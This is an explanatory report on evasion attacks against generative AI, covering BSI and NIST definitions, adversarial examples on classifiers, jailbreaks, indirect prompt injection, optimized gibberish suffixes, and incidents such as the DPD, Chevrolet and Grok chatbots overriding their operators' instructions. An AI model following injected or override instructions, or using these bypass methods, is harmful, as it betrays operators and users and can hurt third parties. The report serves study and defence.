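# Evasion attacks on generative AI: inputs built to bypass safeguards or force unintended outputs

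## What an evasion attack on a generative model is

An evasion attack on a generative AI model is an input that someone crafts, at the time of use, to make the model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. Generative models produce new text, images, sound or video. The input may be a typed request, an uploaded picture, or a web page that the model processes for somebody else. The attacker does not change the model's training or its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

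*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a guide to risks written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes a harmless case. A company has instructed its chatbot to write only what is harmless and factually correct. A user asks for a newspaper article about a scientific study finding that domestic cats are dogs, and the chatbot declines. The user then claims to be an English teacher who needs the article for a class to translate, and says it can be made up. The chatbot writes it. The model and the company's instruction were the same both times, but the second request asked for fiction and gave permission for it, so the demand for factual correctness no longer seemed to apply.

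Alt and colleagues invented this exchange as an illustration. It shows a general difficulty in recognizing attacks, since a real teacher could have typed the same words and a safeguard has only the text to judge by. The second request counts as an attack because the person making it wants misinformation and is using the school as a pretext. BSI's guide accordingly reserves the word "attacker" for people who act deliberately. Text with many accidental spelling mistakes, or in a language the model handles poorly, can also make a model fail, but such failures are not attacks.

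### The model and what surrounds it

A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same request can produce different answers. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other answer, when the input makes the tokens of a refusal likely.

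Developers first train such a model on very large collections of text, which gives it a general command of language. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular tasks. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, often with the help of people who rate its answers.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. A numerical representation of the user's prompt steers every step so that the final picture matches the description. The model has learned to connect descriptions with pictures from large numbers of captioned images. In the second version of their guide, which also covers image and video generators, Alt and colleagues point out that many products put a language model in front of the image generator, which adds detail to the user's description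 and may apply safety rules to it. They conclude that image generators can be manipulated through wording in much the same way as chatbots.

The public never uses the bare model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, safety policies, document retrieval, memory, connections to tools, monitoring and human operators as parts of a deployed system. When a user sends a request, an input filter may check it first. This filter is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels (here, roughly, "allowed" and "not allowed"), and it can stop the request before the main model runs. The application then assembles the main model's input. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, comes first, followed by the user's message and perhaps earlier messages or passages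 from retrieved documents. All of this reaches the model as text, and as Alt and colleagues stress, a language model has no inherent way to tell an instruction from other text. The model then produces an answer, influenced by any safety training it has had, and an output filter may check that answer before the user sees it.

An attack may therefore have to get past one obstacle or several. In the cats example, the system prompt was the only obstacle. An output filter might have blocked the article even after the model had written it. Attacks can do more harm when the model has tools, because some systems treat parts of its output as commands, such as to send an email or run a program. Natanzi and Tang regard this as the most important distinction among attacks by wording: a trick that produces only unwanted text on a chatbot without tools can cause an unwanted action on a connected system.

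### Official definitions, and why they disagree

In version 1.1 of BSI's guide, from April 2024, Alt and colleagues define evasion attacks as changes to a language model's input that are meant to manipulate its responses or bypass its safeguards. They divide these attacks into three kinds.

*Perturbation* means small changes to a text, such as deliberate misspellings, look-alike characters or rare synonyms, that degrade the model's performance. The guide's example is a language model that screens social media for hate speech. The author of a hateful post alters it until the model misclassifies it, though human readers still understand it. This example uses a generative model as a classifier, and perturbation is the kind of evasion attack closest to the older attacks on classifiers.

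*Prompt injection* is wording that draws the model out of the role its developer gave it, whether through safety training or a system prompt. The request from the supposed English teacher is an example.

*Indirect prompt injection* has the same effect, but the attacker hides the instructions in a website, an email or a document. The model reads them while working for someone else, so the user is now the victim. In one of the guide's examples, a mobile game developer hides a sentence praising his own app, phrased as an instruction, in the middle of a 20-page datasheet. When some teenagers use a language model to search the datasheet, it recommends the app to them.

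These categories overlap. Perturbation is defined by how a text is altered and indirect prompt injection by who supplies it, so a third party could plant a perturbed text. BSI changed the categories within a year. Version 2.0, from January 2025, calls the second kind "direct prompt manipulation" and divides it by the safeguard under attack. Alt and colleagues report there that "jailbreaking" often refers to bypassing safeguards within the model itself, such as those from fine-tuning, and "prompt injection" to bypassing safeguards that consist of instructions. By this usage, the cats example is a prompt injection and not a jailbreak, although the user would do the same thing in either case and could hardly know which safeguard had failed. The new version adds that an attacker may simply want to expose a model as incapable.

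Version 1.0 of the guide, from May 2023, used "adversarial attacks" as the umbrella term. A footnote in version 1.1 explains the change to "evasion attacks". People often used the two terms interchangeably, but "adversarial attack" tended to mean any attack specific to AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used "evasion attack" for this category in its taxonomy of the time, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024). BSI had already applied the term to crafted inputs for neural networks in *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), and has since used it in the title of a separate guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*. According to Paganini (2025), in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the term in that guide covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial inputs, all at runtime rather than in training.

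NIST uses "evasion" more narrowly than BSI, which took the word from it. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive AI, which mostly means classifiers and similar systems, from generative AI. Evasion appears only on the predictive side, where it means producing "adversarial examples", inputs altered, often minimally, so that the model assigns them to a class the attacker chooses. For generative AI, the main headings are poisoning, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. The separation is not complete, since the predictive side's examples of evasion in text include an attack on chatbots in which a drawing made of typed characters replaces a forbidden word.

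Some entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, fit NIST's division. Vassilev and colleagues cite it for demonstrations of evasion against malware detectors, which are classifiers. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed how to get data out of Slack's AI assistant. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites the ATLAS entry for this case under its title, "Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection". These few entries don't establish a rule for the whole knowledge base.

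Researchers do not agree on the terms either, including narrower ones such as jailbreaking and prompt injection. For Natanzi and Tang, jailbreaking means getting a model to violate safety policies, and prompt injection means getting the model or the application to treat the attacker's content as instructions, so jailbreaking can be a goal of prompt injection. They also use "evasion" for slipping past the safety filters around a model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack categories across the research literature, restricts prompt injection to instructions from external sources such as web pages and files, which would exclude BSI's cats example. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) was still proposing a shared vocabulary for prompt injection, with nine dimensions along which attacks can differ. The Decoder's news article *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to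 protect LLMs from persistent threats* explains BSI's "evasion attacks" as malicious instructions inside otherwise harmless content, which is only the third of BSI's kinds.

Usage is unsettled, so this report uses "evasion attack" in BSI's broad sense, to mean any input crafted at the time of use to make a trained model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. A "jailbreak" is an evasion attack by the user that gets restricted output from a model, whichever safeguard it bypasses. "Indirect prompt injection" means instructions that a third party plants in content the model reads for its user.

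### Where evasion ends

Poisoning is the easiest of the neighbouring attacks to distinguish from evasion, at least in principle. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, so the damage is done before anyone types a request. A backdoor has features of both, since the attacker first trains a hidden trigger into the model and later supplies an input that contains it. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive AI that need control over both training data and later inputs. Attacks on retrieval are harder to classify. If an attacker plants a false text among the documents a chatbot consults, version 2.0 of BSI's guide classifies this as poisoning, though no training takes place and the text reaches the model as part of its input. If the planted text contains instructions, it is also an indirect prompt injection. Natanzi and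 Tang accept such overlaps and do not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive.

Data extraction has a different aim from evasion but may use the same means. An attacker can use carefully chosen inputs to reconstruct passages of the training data, another user's conversation or the hidden system prompt. BSI classes all of these as privacy attacks. One attack often helps with the other. A stolen system prompt helps an attacker prepare a prompt injection, and indirect prompt injection is a common way to steal a chat history.

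An evasion attack by definition leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not include fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning can weaken or remove the safeguards added by safety training, and once they are gone, a plainly worded request may be enough without any trick. Natanzi and Tang therefore treat attackers who can supply fine-tuning data or model updates as a separate type.

Much harmful use involves no attack. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite email in good German and sends it to his victims has used the product as its makers intended. BSI's guide lists misinformation, fraudulent emails and help with malware under "misuse", and Alt and colleagues state that these are not attacks on AI in the sense of IT security, because the model's function of generating text is unchanged. NIST's taxonomy uses the term differently. In its index, the entry under "misuse violations" is prompt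 injection, so the word there covers harmful use that an attack has made possible. A figure for chatbot misuse is therefore of little help in estimating how often evasion attacks succeed unless it also states whether a safeguard was in the way.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can search for a working input depends on how much access he has to the system. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels of access for predictive AI, and these levels apply to generative models with small adjustments.

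An attacker with *white-box* access knows everything about the system. For an evasion attack on a generative model, the weights matter most because the attacker can use them to compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access, as does a developer testing their own product. White-box access is a strong assumption for outsiders, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

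With *black-box access and scores*, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives numerical scores along with each result. A classifier may report its confidence in its label, and a language model's interface may report the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. By changing an input slightly and seeing how the scores change, the attacker can estimate the gradient.

With *black-box access to the output only*, the attacker gets no numerical scores, only a classifier's final label or the text that a chatbot would show any customer. The text is more informative than a label, since a weak refusal reads differently from a firm one, but the attacker has to judge that difference without a score.

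Security researchers call the range between these extremes gray-box. An attacker may know which family of models a product runs on without knowing its system prompt, or may have extracted the system prompt without having the weights. Keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it seems to, because an attacker can craft an input on a substitute model he controls and then try it on the target. If the input works on the target, researchers say the attack transfers.

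Knowledge of the defences is best treated separately from access to the model. NIST's taxonomy includes it in white-box access, but someone can read a published description of a filter and design an attack tailored to it, called an adaptive attack, without seeing the weights of the model behind it. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection may have less access than any of the levels above. Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who controls some content that a system may later retrieve or summarise, such as a web page or a support ticket. This attacker may never see what the model did with that content.

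## How attacking a generator differs from attacking a classifier

Researchers studied evasion attacks on classifiers for years before chatbots became a target, and much of that work concerns one problem. A classifier f assigns the correct label y to an input x. The attacker looks for a change d, of size at most e, that makes the classifier mislabel x + d. If x is a picture, it is a list of pixel brightnesses, and researchers often measure the size of d by the largest change to any single pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), e = 0.02 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to 0.02. An attack is *targeted* if it must produce one particular wrong label and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do.

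### The classic problem and its history

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) described an early general method. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The method follows the gradient to search for the input with the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance of the original. It keeps lowering the score after crossing the threshold, because an input that only just crosses would fail if the defender moved the threshold slightly.

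Biggio and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that detected malware in PDF files by counting keywords in each file's structure. They allowed the attack only to add keywords, because adding objects to a PDF is easy but removing them without corrupting the file is hard. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real classifier. The simplest version of the attack was less effective against neural networks, mainly because their score was almost flat far from the threshold, so the search had no direction to follow. When the search was also steered towards inputs that resembled legitimate files, the attack worked on neural networks too.

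In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a neural network give a picture a label of their choice. They found a barely visible one for every network and picture they tried, and got one network to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Random noise was far less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, while much smaller computed changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different pictures. Among six models for handwritten digits, a second model misclassified from 2% to 87% of the digits altered to fool the first.

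Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can have a large effect, even on a linear classifier, simply because there are many input values to change. Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 input values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat", a negative score means "dog", and a certain picture scores +1.5. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every value that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0, to −0.5, and the label becomes "dog".

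No pixel has shifted by more than about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each shift at random, most of the shifts would have cancelled out and the score would typically have changed by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. The most the score can change is the size of the shift to each input times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. It therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the shift to each one stays the same size.

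Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues believed that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, because developers design them that way to make training easier. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by e in whichever direction increases the network's error. Against a linear classifier, no other change of up to e per pixel does more damage. One linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it. Each pixel moved by 0.25, which is easy to see, but people could still read the digits. The explanation is disputed for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces, whereas the explanation assumes a single one.

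Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in one formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed d of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep even this loss small. To solve the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent*, which takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places but produced about equally strong attacks, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based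 attack would do much better.

They then trained classifiers on the attacked pictures. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, and their model for small colour photographs 46% of the time. They concluded that secure neural networks were within reach, but even this simple problem remains largely unsolved, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That paper, by researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, compares the problem with the newer attacks on language models.

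*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential account of why harmful directions exist and why attacks transfer. In the paper, a pattern in the data is a *useful feature* if it correlates with the correct label on average, and a *robust feature* if it still does so after the worst allowed change. Some features are useful but not robust. They help on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with a change that people can't see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns these features as well as ones people recognize, such as ears and tails.

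To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Since nothing a person could see in the training pictures matched the labels, the invisible changes must have contained real information about the labelled classes. This also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features will fool both.

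Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this was the only cause, and pointed to another researcher's adversarial examples that use no such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features remain useful under other kinds of training. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes that debate and reports the conclusion that these features may be shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, they are less informative about cats than the experiment suggests, but models trained the same way could still share them, and attacks could still transfer.

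### What changes with a generator

A classifier's label can be checked against the correct label in the test set, but a chatbot can answer a request in many acceptable ways, so there is no single correct answer to check against. Suppose an attacker wants the newspaper article about cats being dogs, and the chatbot writes one that is plainly a parody. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether the attack succeeded. Early studies of jailbreaks used a crude rule that searched the answer for certain phrases. Most studies now use a language model as the judge, but it also makes errors. Even clearly harmful output does not always reveal a new weakness. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who types something harmful and asks the model to repeat it.

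Attacks on systems with tools are often easier to score. If the attacker wants the model to send an email, the tester can check whether it sent one. The difficulty is building a test environment realistic enough for the result to be meaningful.

The attacker's search also changes, because text comes in whole tokens. An attacker can make a pixel 0.02 brighter but cannot move a word 2% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient can indicate which replacement might help, but it is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a larger one. Biggio and colleagues had met a mild form of this problem, since a file cannot contain half a keyword, and proposed choosing the possible neighbouring input that best matched the gradient's direction. Language models have vastly more possible inputs, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that a small change in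 wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. Methods that optimise an attack token by token therefore use gradients as a guide and test many candidates.

Nor does the change have to be small. It was never clear that real attackers of classifiers needed to keep it small either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the assumptions behind well over fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which gave the attacker a random starting picture and a maximum size of change. Goodfellow was one of the authors. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

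- a change that nobody can distinguish from the original
- any change that preserves the original's content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input that delivers a certain content or function
- any input at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers must keep their changes too small to notice. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture to get past copyright detection, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less skill than computing a subtle pattern for it. A subtle change may help an attacker go undetected for longer, but the attack doesn't require it. The usual measures of a change's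 size are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change, but hardly anyone would see it.

For image classifiers, a limit on the size of the change ensures that the original label still applies. If the attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A jailbreak needs no such limit because, as Rando and colleagues explain, an output that a chatbot must never produce remains forbidden whatever the user typed. The user can write one line or fifty pages, and so belongs to the last of Gilmer's groups. However, a fixed e let researchers compare two defences under the same conditions, and nobody has found an equally natural measure for text.

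A classifier outputs a single label, while a language model writes its answer token by token, so the opening affects what follows. Some computed attacks are designed only to make the model begin by agreeing. A conversation gives the attacker more chances, because they can read each reply before writing the next message, or split a forbidden request into questions that are each harmless on their own. A model with tools may take several actions before giving a final answer. This can also make the attacker's work harder, because they often cannot see the intermediate steps and so cannot tell which one went wrong.

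The last difference is that the best attacks on language models tend to come from people rather than algorithms. The same is true in most of computer security, where people find the best attacks with software to help them. Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, regard picture classifiers as the exception, because algorithms that need little computation, such as projected gradient descent, broke their defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers expected the same with language models, but experts working by trial and error routinely outperformed the automated methods. One reason is that many successful attacks rely on role-play, persuasion or long conversations, which are hard to express as a quantity for a computer to maximise, and optimisation tends to produce gibberish instead.

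Human attackers tend to outperform automated attacks, but not always. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they were given, but an automated search that the researchers tailored to its targets also defeated two defences more than 95% of the time.

| | Attack on a picture classifier | Attack on a generative language model |
|---|---|---|
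| Attacker's aim | A wrong label | Restricted text or an unwanted action |
| Test of success | Comparison with the correct label | A judge, or a direct check if the aim is an action |
| Material to change | Pixel values, by any amount | Whole tokens |
| Limit on the change | Usually a maximum size e | Usually none |
| Output | One label | A sequence of tokens, often over several turns or tool calls |
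| Strongest attackers | Algorithms that use gradients | Often human experts, sometimes automated search |

### When a filter guards the generator

When a safety filter guards a generative model, the attacker also has to defeat the filter, which is a classifier. Suppose a company installs a filter to stop staff from chatting about football with the office chatbot. An employee can disguise his question with odd spellings, but he has to change it enough that the filter doesn't recognise the subject and block it, while keeping it clear enough for the chatbot to understand. If he changes too much, the question gets through, but the chatbot answers something else.

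When a filter screens a generator's input, an attacker's prompt must look harmless to the filter and still carry its meaning to the generator. This is possible only if the generator can recover a meaning that the filter misses, so the attack depends on a gap between the two systems and not on a weakness in either one alone. If a filter screens the output, the answer must likewise look harmless to the filter and still be useful to the person who asked for it.

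The first half of the constraint, getting past the filter, is a classic evasion problem because the filter is itself a classifier, usually with a score and a threshold behind its decision. The second half, keeping the meaning of the disguised question, replaces the limit e. Biggio and colleagues dealt with the same combination in their PDF files, since a file that no longer contains a working exploit is useless to the attacker, however innocent it looks. Gilmer's list includes this case as an input that must deliver a certain content or function. Attacking a generator differs in how the second half is checked. A program can count changed keywords or pixels instantly, but to find out whether a disguised question has kept its meaning, the attacker has to run the generator and judge the answer.

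A language model can also be used as a classifier, as in BSI's example of a model that screens social media for hate speech. Evading such a moderator is again the classic problem, except that the attacker must preserve the post's meaning. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewritten post as a success only if the moderator lets it through and a second model judges that people would still recognise the original intent. After twelve rounds of automated rewriting, an average of 80.3% of the posts met both conditions across seven leading models.

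That figure is high partly because the starting material was posts that had already escaped moderation on real platforms. It also provides little direct evidence about filters in front of chatbots, because a moderated post has to be readable by people, whereas a disguised question has to be interpretable by a generator, and some text meets only one of these requirements.

### New problems or old ones

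Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. They list seven difficulties and find six of them in both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The seventh, deciding what belongs to the training data, matters for other attacks.

Attacks on generators are hard to define because there is no correct answer to compare the output with and no limit on the input. This also makes them harder to defend against. For changes of limited size, researchers have built *certified* defences for classifiers, which come with a proof that no change up to that size will alter the label. Such a proof needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure, and neither exists for chatbots. Developers instead train against known attacks, add filters or alter the input at random, and Rando and colleagues see no way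 to formally quantify the security these methods provide.

Evaluation is harder for a generator than for a classifier because the tester has to judge harm in free text and also check that the defence has not made the model much less useful. A chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless. Many of the most important models are also closed systems that their developers update without announcement, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

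Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier must recognize guacamole and never give that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same forbidden information can take many forms, including a series of harmless answers, so it is hard even to test whether a chatbot always avoids revealing it. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst attack, which is what security depends on.

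Rando and colleagues take more seriously the suggestion that the problems look harder because researchers are finally studying real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that showing an attack on a real system can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow problems with clear rules, much like the old one with its limit e, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Gilmer and colleagues objected to the old problem as a model of security but did not object to studying it for other reasons.

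Nasr and colleagues take the opposite view, that jailbreaks and prompt injections are instances of the "exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both the Nasr paper and the Rando paper.

An attacker who knows the defence and moves second has the same advantage against a chatbot as against a picture classifier. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 classifier defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. Nasr and colleagues added 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. In both periods, researchers often tested a defence with attacks not designed to defeat it.

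In both kinds of attack, the defender commits to a defense first and the attacker then adapts to it. The tools for measuring this contest on image classifiers are harder to apply to generative AI systems. They work best on filters and moderators, which still have labels and scores. When the target is a model's own refusals, the tester must still decide which answers count as a success, even with the best adaptive attacker.

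## What attackers try to achieve

Which outputs count as a success depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after a refund needs a shop's chatbot to promise one, while someone who wants to embarrass the shop can use almost any rude or foolish answer. Version 1.1 of BSI's guide, by Alt and colleagues, lists two possible results of an evasion attack: misbehaviour the developer could not have predicted, and a specific output the attacker wants. Version 2.0 adds a further aim, discrediting the model.

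Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by four objectives:

- *availability*: disrupting other people's timely and consistent access to the system
- *integrity*: making the system work against its purpose and produce output that suits the attacker
- *privacy*: obtaining restricted information that the system contains or can reach
- *misuse enablement*: getting round the technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use

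Only misuse enablement is new with generative AI, and not everyone treats it as a separate category. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) counts jailbreaks as attacks on integrity, because they break safeguards that are part of the system. A separate category is useful because it shows who is harmed. Integrity attacks typically harm the system's users or its operator, whereas a jailbreak gives the user what they asked for and may harm people who have never used the system.

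Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, tested how many aims one method could serve. They wrote each aim as a formula and had a computer search for the input that best satisfied it. Their main target was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's LLaMA-2, to which they had white-box access. The results show what an input can make such a model do, but they don't estimate how often attacks succeed on current commercial products.

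### A specific output or action

A fixed text is the simplest aim to write down. Let t be the text the attacker wants, x the attacker's input and c everything else the model receives. The attacker looks for

max over x of p(t | c, x)

where p is the probability that the model answers with t. Because a language model writes token by token, p is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in t. Suppose the target is "Cats are dogs", each word is one token, and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02. The sentence then has a probability of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. An attack that raises the three values to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 produces the sentence in about 77% of answers.

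Geiping and colleagues used a more general version:

min over x of the average of [ L(before + x + after + t) ]

The plus signs join pieces of text, and "before" and "after" are the context on either side of the attack. The loss L is low when t is likely. Averaging over many contexts favours an input that works whatever else the conversation contains. The search can also be limited to certain tokens, such as Chinese characters or symbols without letters.

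One deliberately neutral test used a sequence of random numbers as the target. The model never gave this answer to an ordinary message, but it did every time with an attack of 256 tokens. To score an attack, the researchers usually generated 50 answers and measured how much of the target text appeared in each. Their "attack success rate" is the average of these shares, so a rate of 80% can mean that most answers contained most of the target, not necessarily that 80% of the attempts succeeded completely.

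Another test had the model play a car dealer's chatbot. The system prompt stated that all sales were final, that the chatbot's answers were legally binding and that it must never give a refund. A customer then asked for his money back on a $100,000 Honda Civic, in a message that ended with 64 tokens of apparent gibberish. The model agreed to a full refund and asked for his bank details. This attack had a success rate of 100%, compared with 41% for an attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and about 10% for a symbols-only attack on the small model. The dealer would lose money only if somebody honoured the promise or if the chatbot were connected to software that pays refunds.

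The victim can also be the user. Geiping and colleagues built a string of Chinese characters that made the model return a web link they had chosen when a user asked for a translation. Chinese speakers would recognise the string as nonsense, but someone who can't read Chinese might well paste it into a chatbot to find out what it means. The researchers did not test whether people would click on the link.

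If t is a command that other software will execute, the same formula describes an action. Alt and colleagues give the example of a web application that solves math problems by running code that a language model writes. An attacker words a problem so that the model writes code that encrypts the connected database or sends him its contents. BSI's guide lists this case under misuse but notes that such cases often involve prompt injection.

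### Any output from a forbidden set

A user who wants a newspaper article about cats being dogs doesn't care about its exact wording. If F is the set of all texts that would serve him, his aim is

max over x of the sum of p(t | c, x) for every t in F

Many different texts would meet this goal. Suppose a model could write 1,000 different versions of the article, each with a probability of 0.01%. An attacker who wanted one specific version would get it once in 10,000 attempts, but one who accepted any version would succeed once in ten.

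Nobody can calculate this sum for a real model, because F contains too many texts and nobody has a list of them. Attackers and testers therefore replace it with something they can measure. They may maximise the score that a judge gives the answer, or target a fixed opening that makes the rest of a forbidden answer likely. A fixed target can also lead the model to produce false claims beyond the target itself. In an experiment, Geiping and colleagues made LLaMA-2 state that the president of the United States was Dwight Schrute, a television comedy character, and the model then added details of its own, such as a new location for the capital.

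The two substitutes may not match what the attacker wants. If a model begins by agreeing to a request and then gets everything wrong, its answer has still passed the safeguard, and the operator may record a safeguard failure. That answer is useless to an attacker who needed correct information, but the errors don't matter to one who wants misinformation.

Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks without regard to the restricted subject, because the same techniques often work across subjects and models. But the damage does depend on the subject. Geiping and colleagues mention a travel company's chatbot that users persuade to do their homework, which costs the operator little more than some computing time. When an answer helps someone commit a crime, the harm falls on victims who have no influence over the model's safeguards or the attacker's access to it.

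### One embarrassing output

An attacker who wants to discredit a model or its operator can choose the question as well as the answer, try as often as he likes and publish only the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a usable screenshot, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The attempts can come from one person or from a thousand customers who each try once for fun.

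An attacker who wants to make fun of a company can publish even an inconsistent answer from its model, without editing it. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, inputs of 8 to 16 tokens made several chat models begin their answers with a swear word. Some of the models then produced protests or apologies, and one described the conversation as a safe and respectful space. Such answers have little value for most other aims.

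Public cases are harder to classify than experiments, since a product can embarrass its operator without any attack. In *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, Gerken (2024) reported for BBC News that the parcel company's chatbot swore at a customer in Britain in January 2024 and wrote a poem about how useless it was. The customer, Ashley Beauchamp, was trying to find a missing parcel. When the chatbot could not help, he began to experiment, and asked it to swear and to ignore its rules. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it switched off the AI part of the chat. Beauchamp's request was an evasion attack in the broad sense, though a very simple one. If DPD's explanation is right, the update had removed or weakened whatever would normally have stopped it. The chatbot's failure to find the parcel was a product fault unrelated to any attack.

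A month earlier, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had discovered that its sales chatbot would also write computer code. Notopoulos (2023) described what followed in the Business Insider article *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site. Then all hell broke loose*. One visitor, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each offer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. This was an attack, because Bakke replaced the dealer's instructions with his own. It was also a design fault, since a sales assistant doesn't need to write code or agree to a price. Bakke seems to have wanted a specific output, a binding sale, but he got publicity. The refund experiment by Geiping and colleagues loosely follows this case.

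In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered some users' public posts on the social network X with antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, which puts much of the blame on users. A few days later, xAI apologised and instead blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. The update added instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to fear causing offence. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts. Some users did provoke the chatbot on purpose, and their posts meet the definition of an attack. By xAI's account, though, a post could have this effect without any trick, because the company had instructed the chatbot to imitate what it read. No outside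 body has confirmed that account, but it is more specific than Musk's and less convenient for the company.

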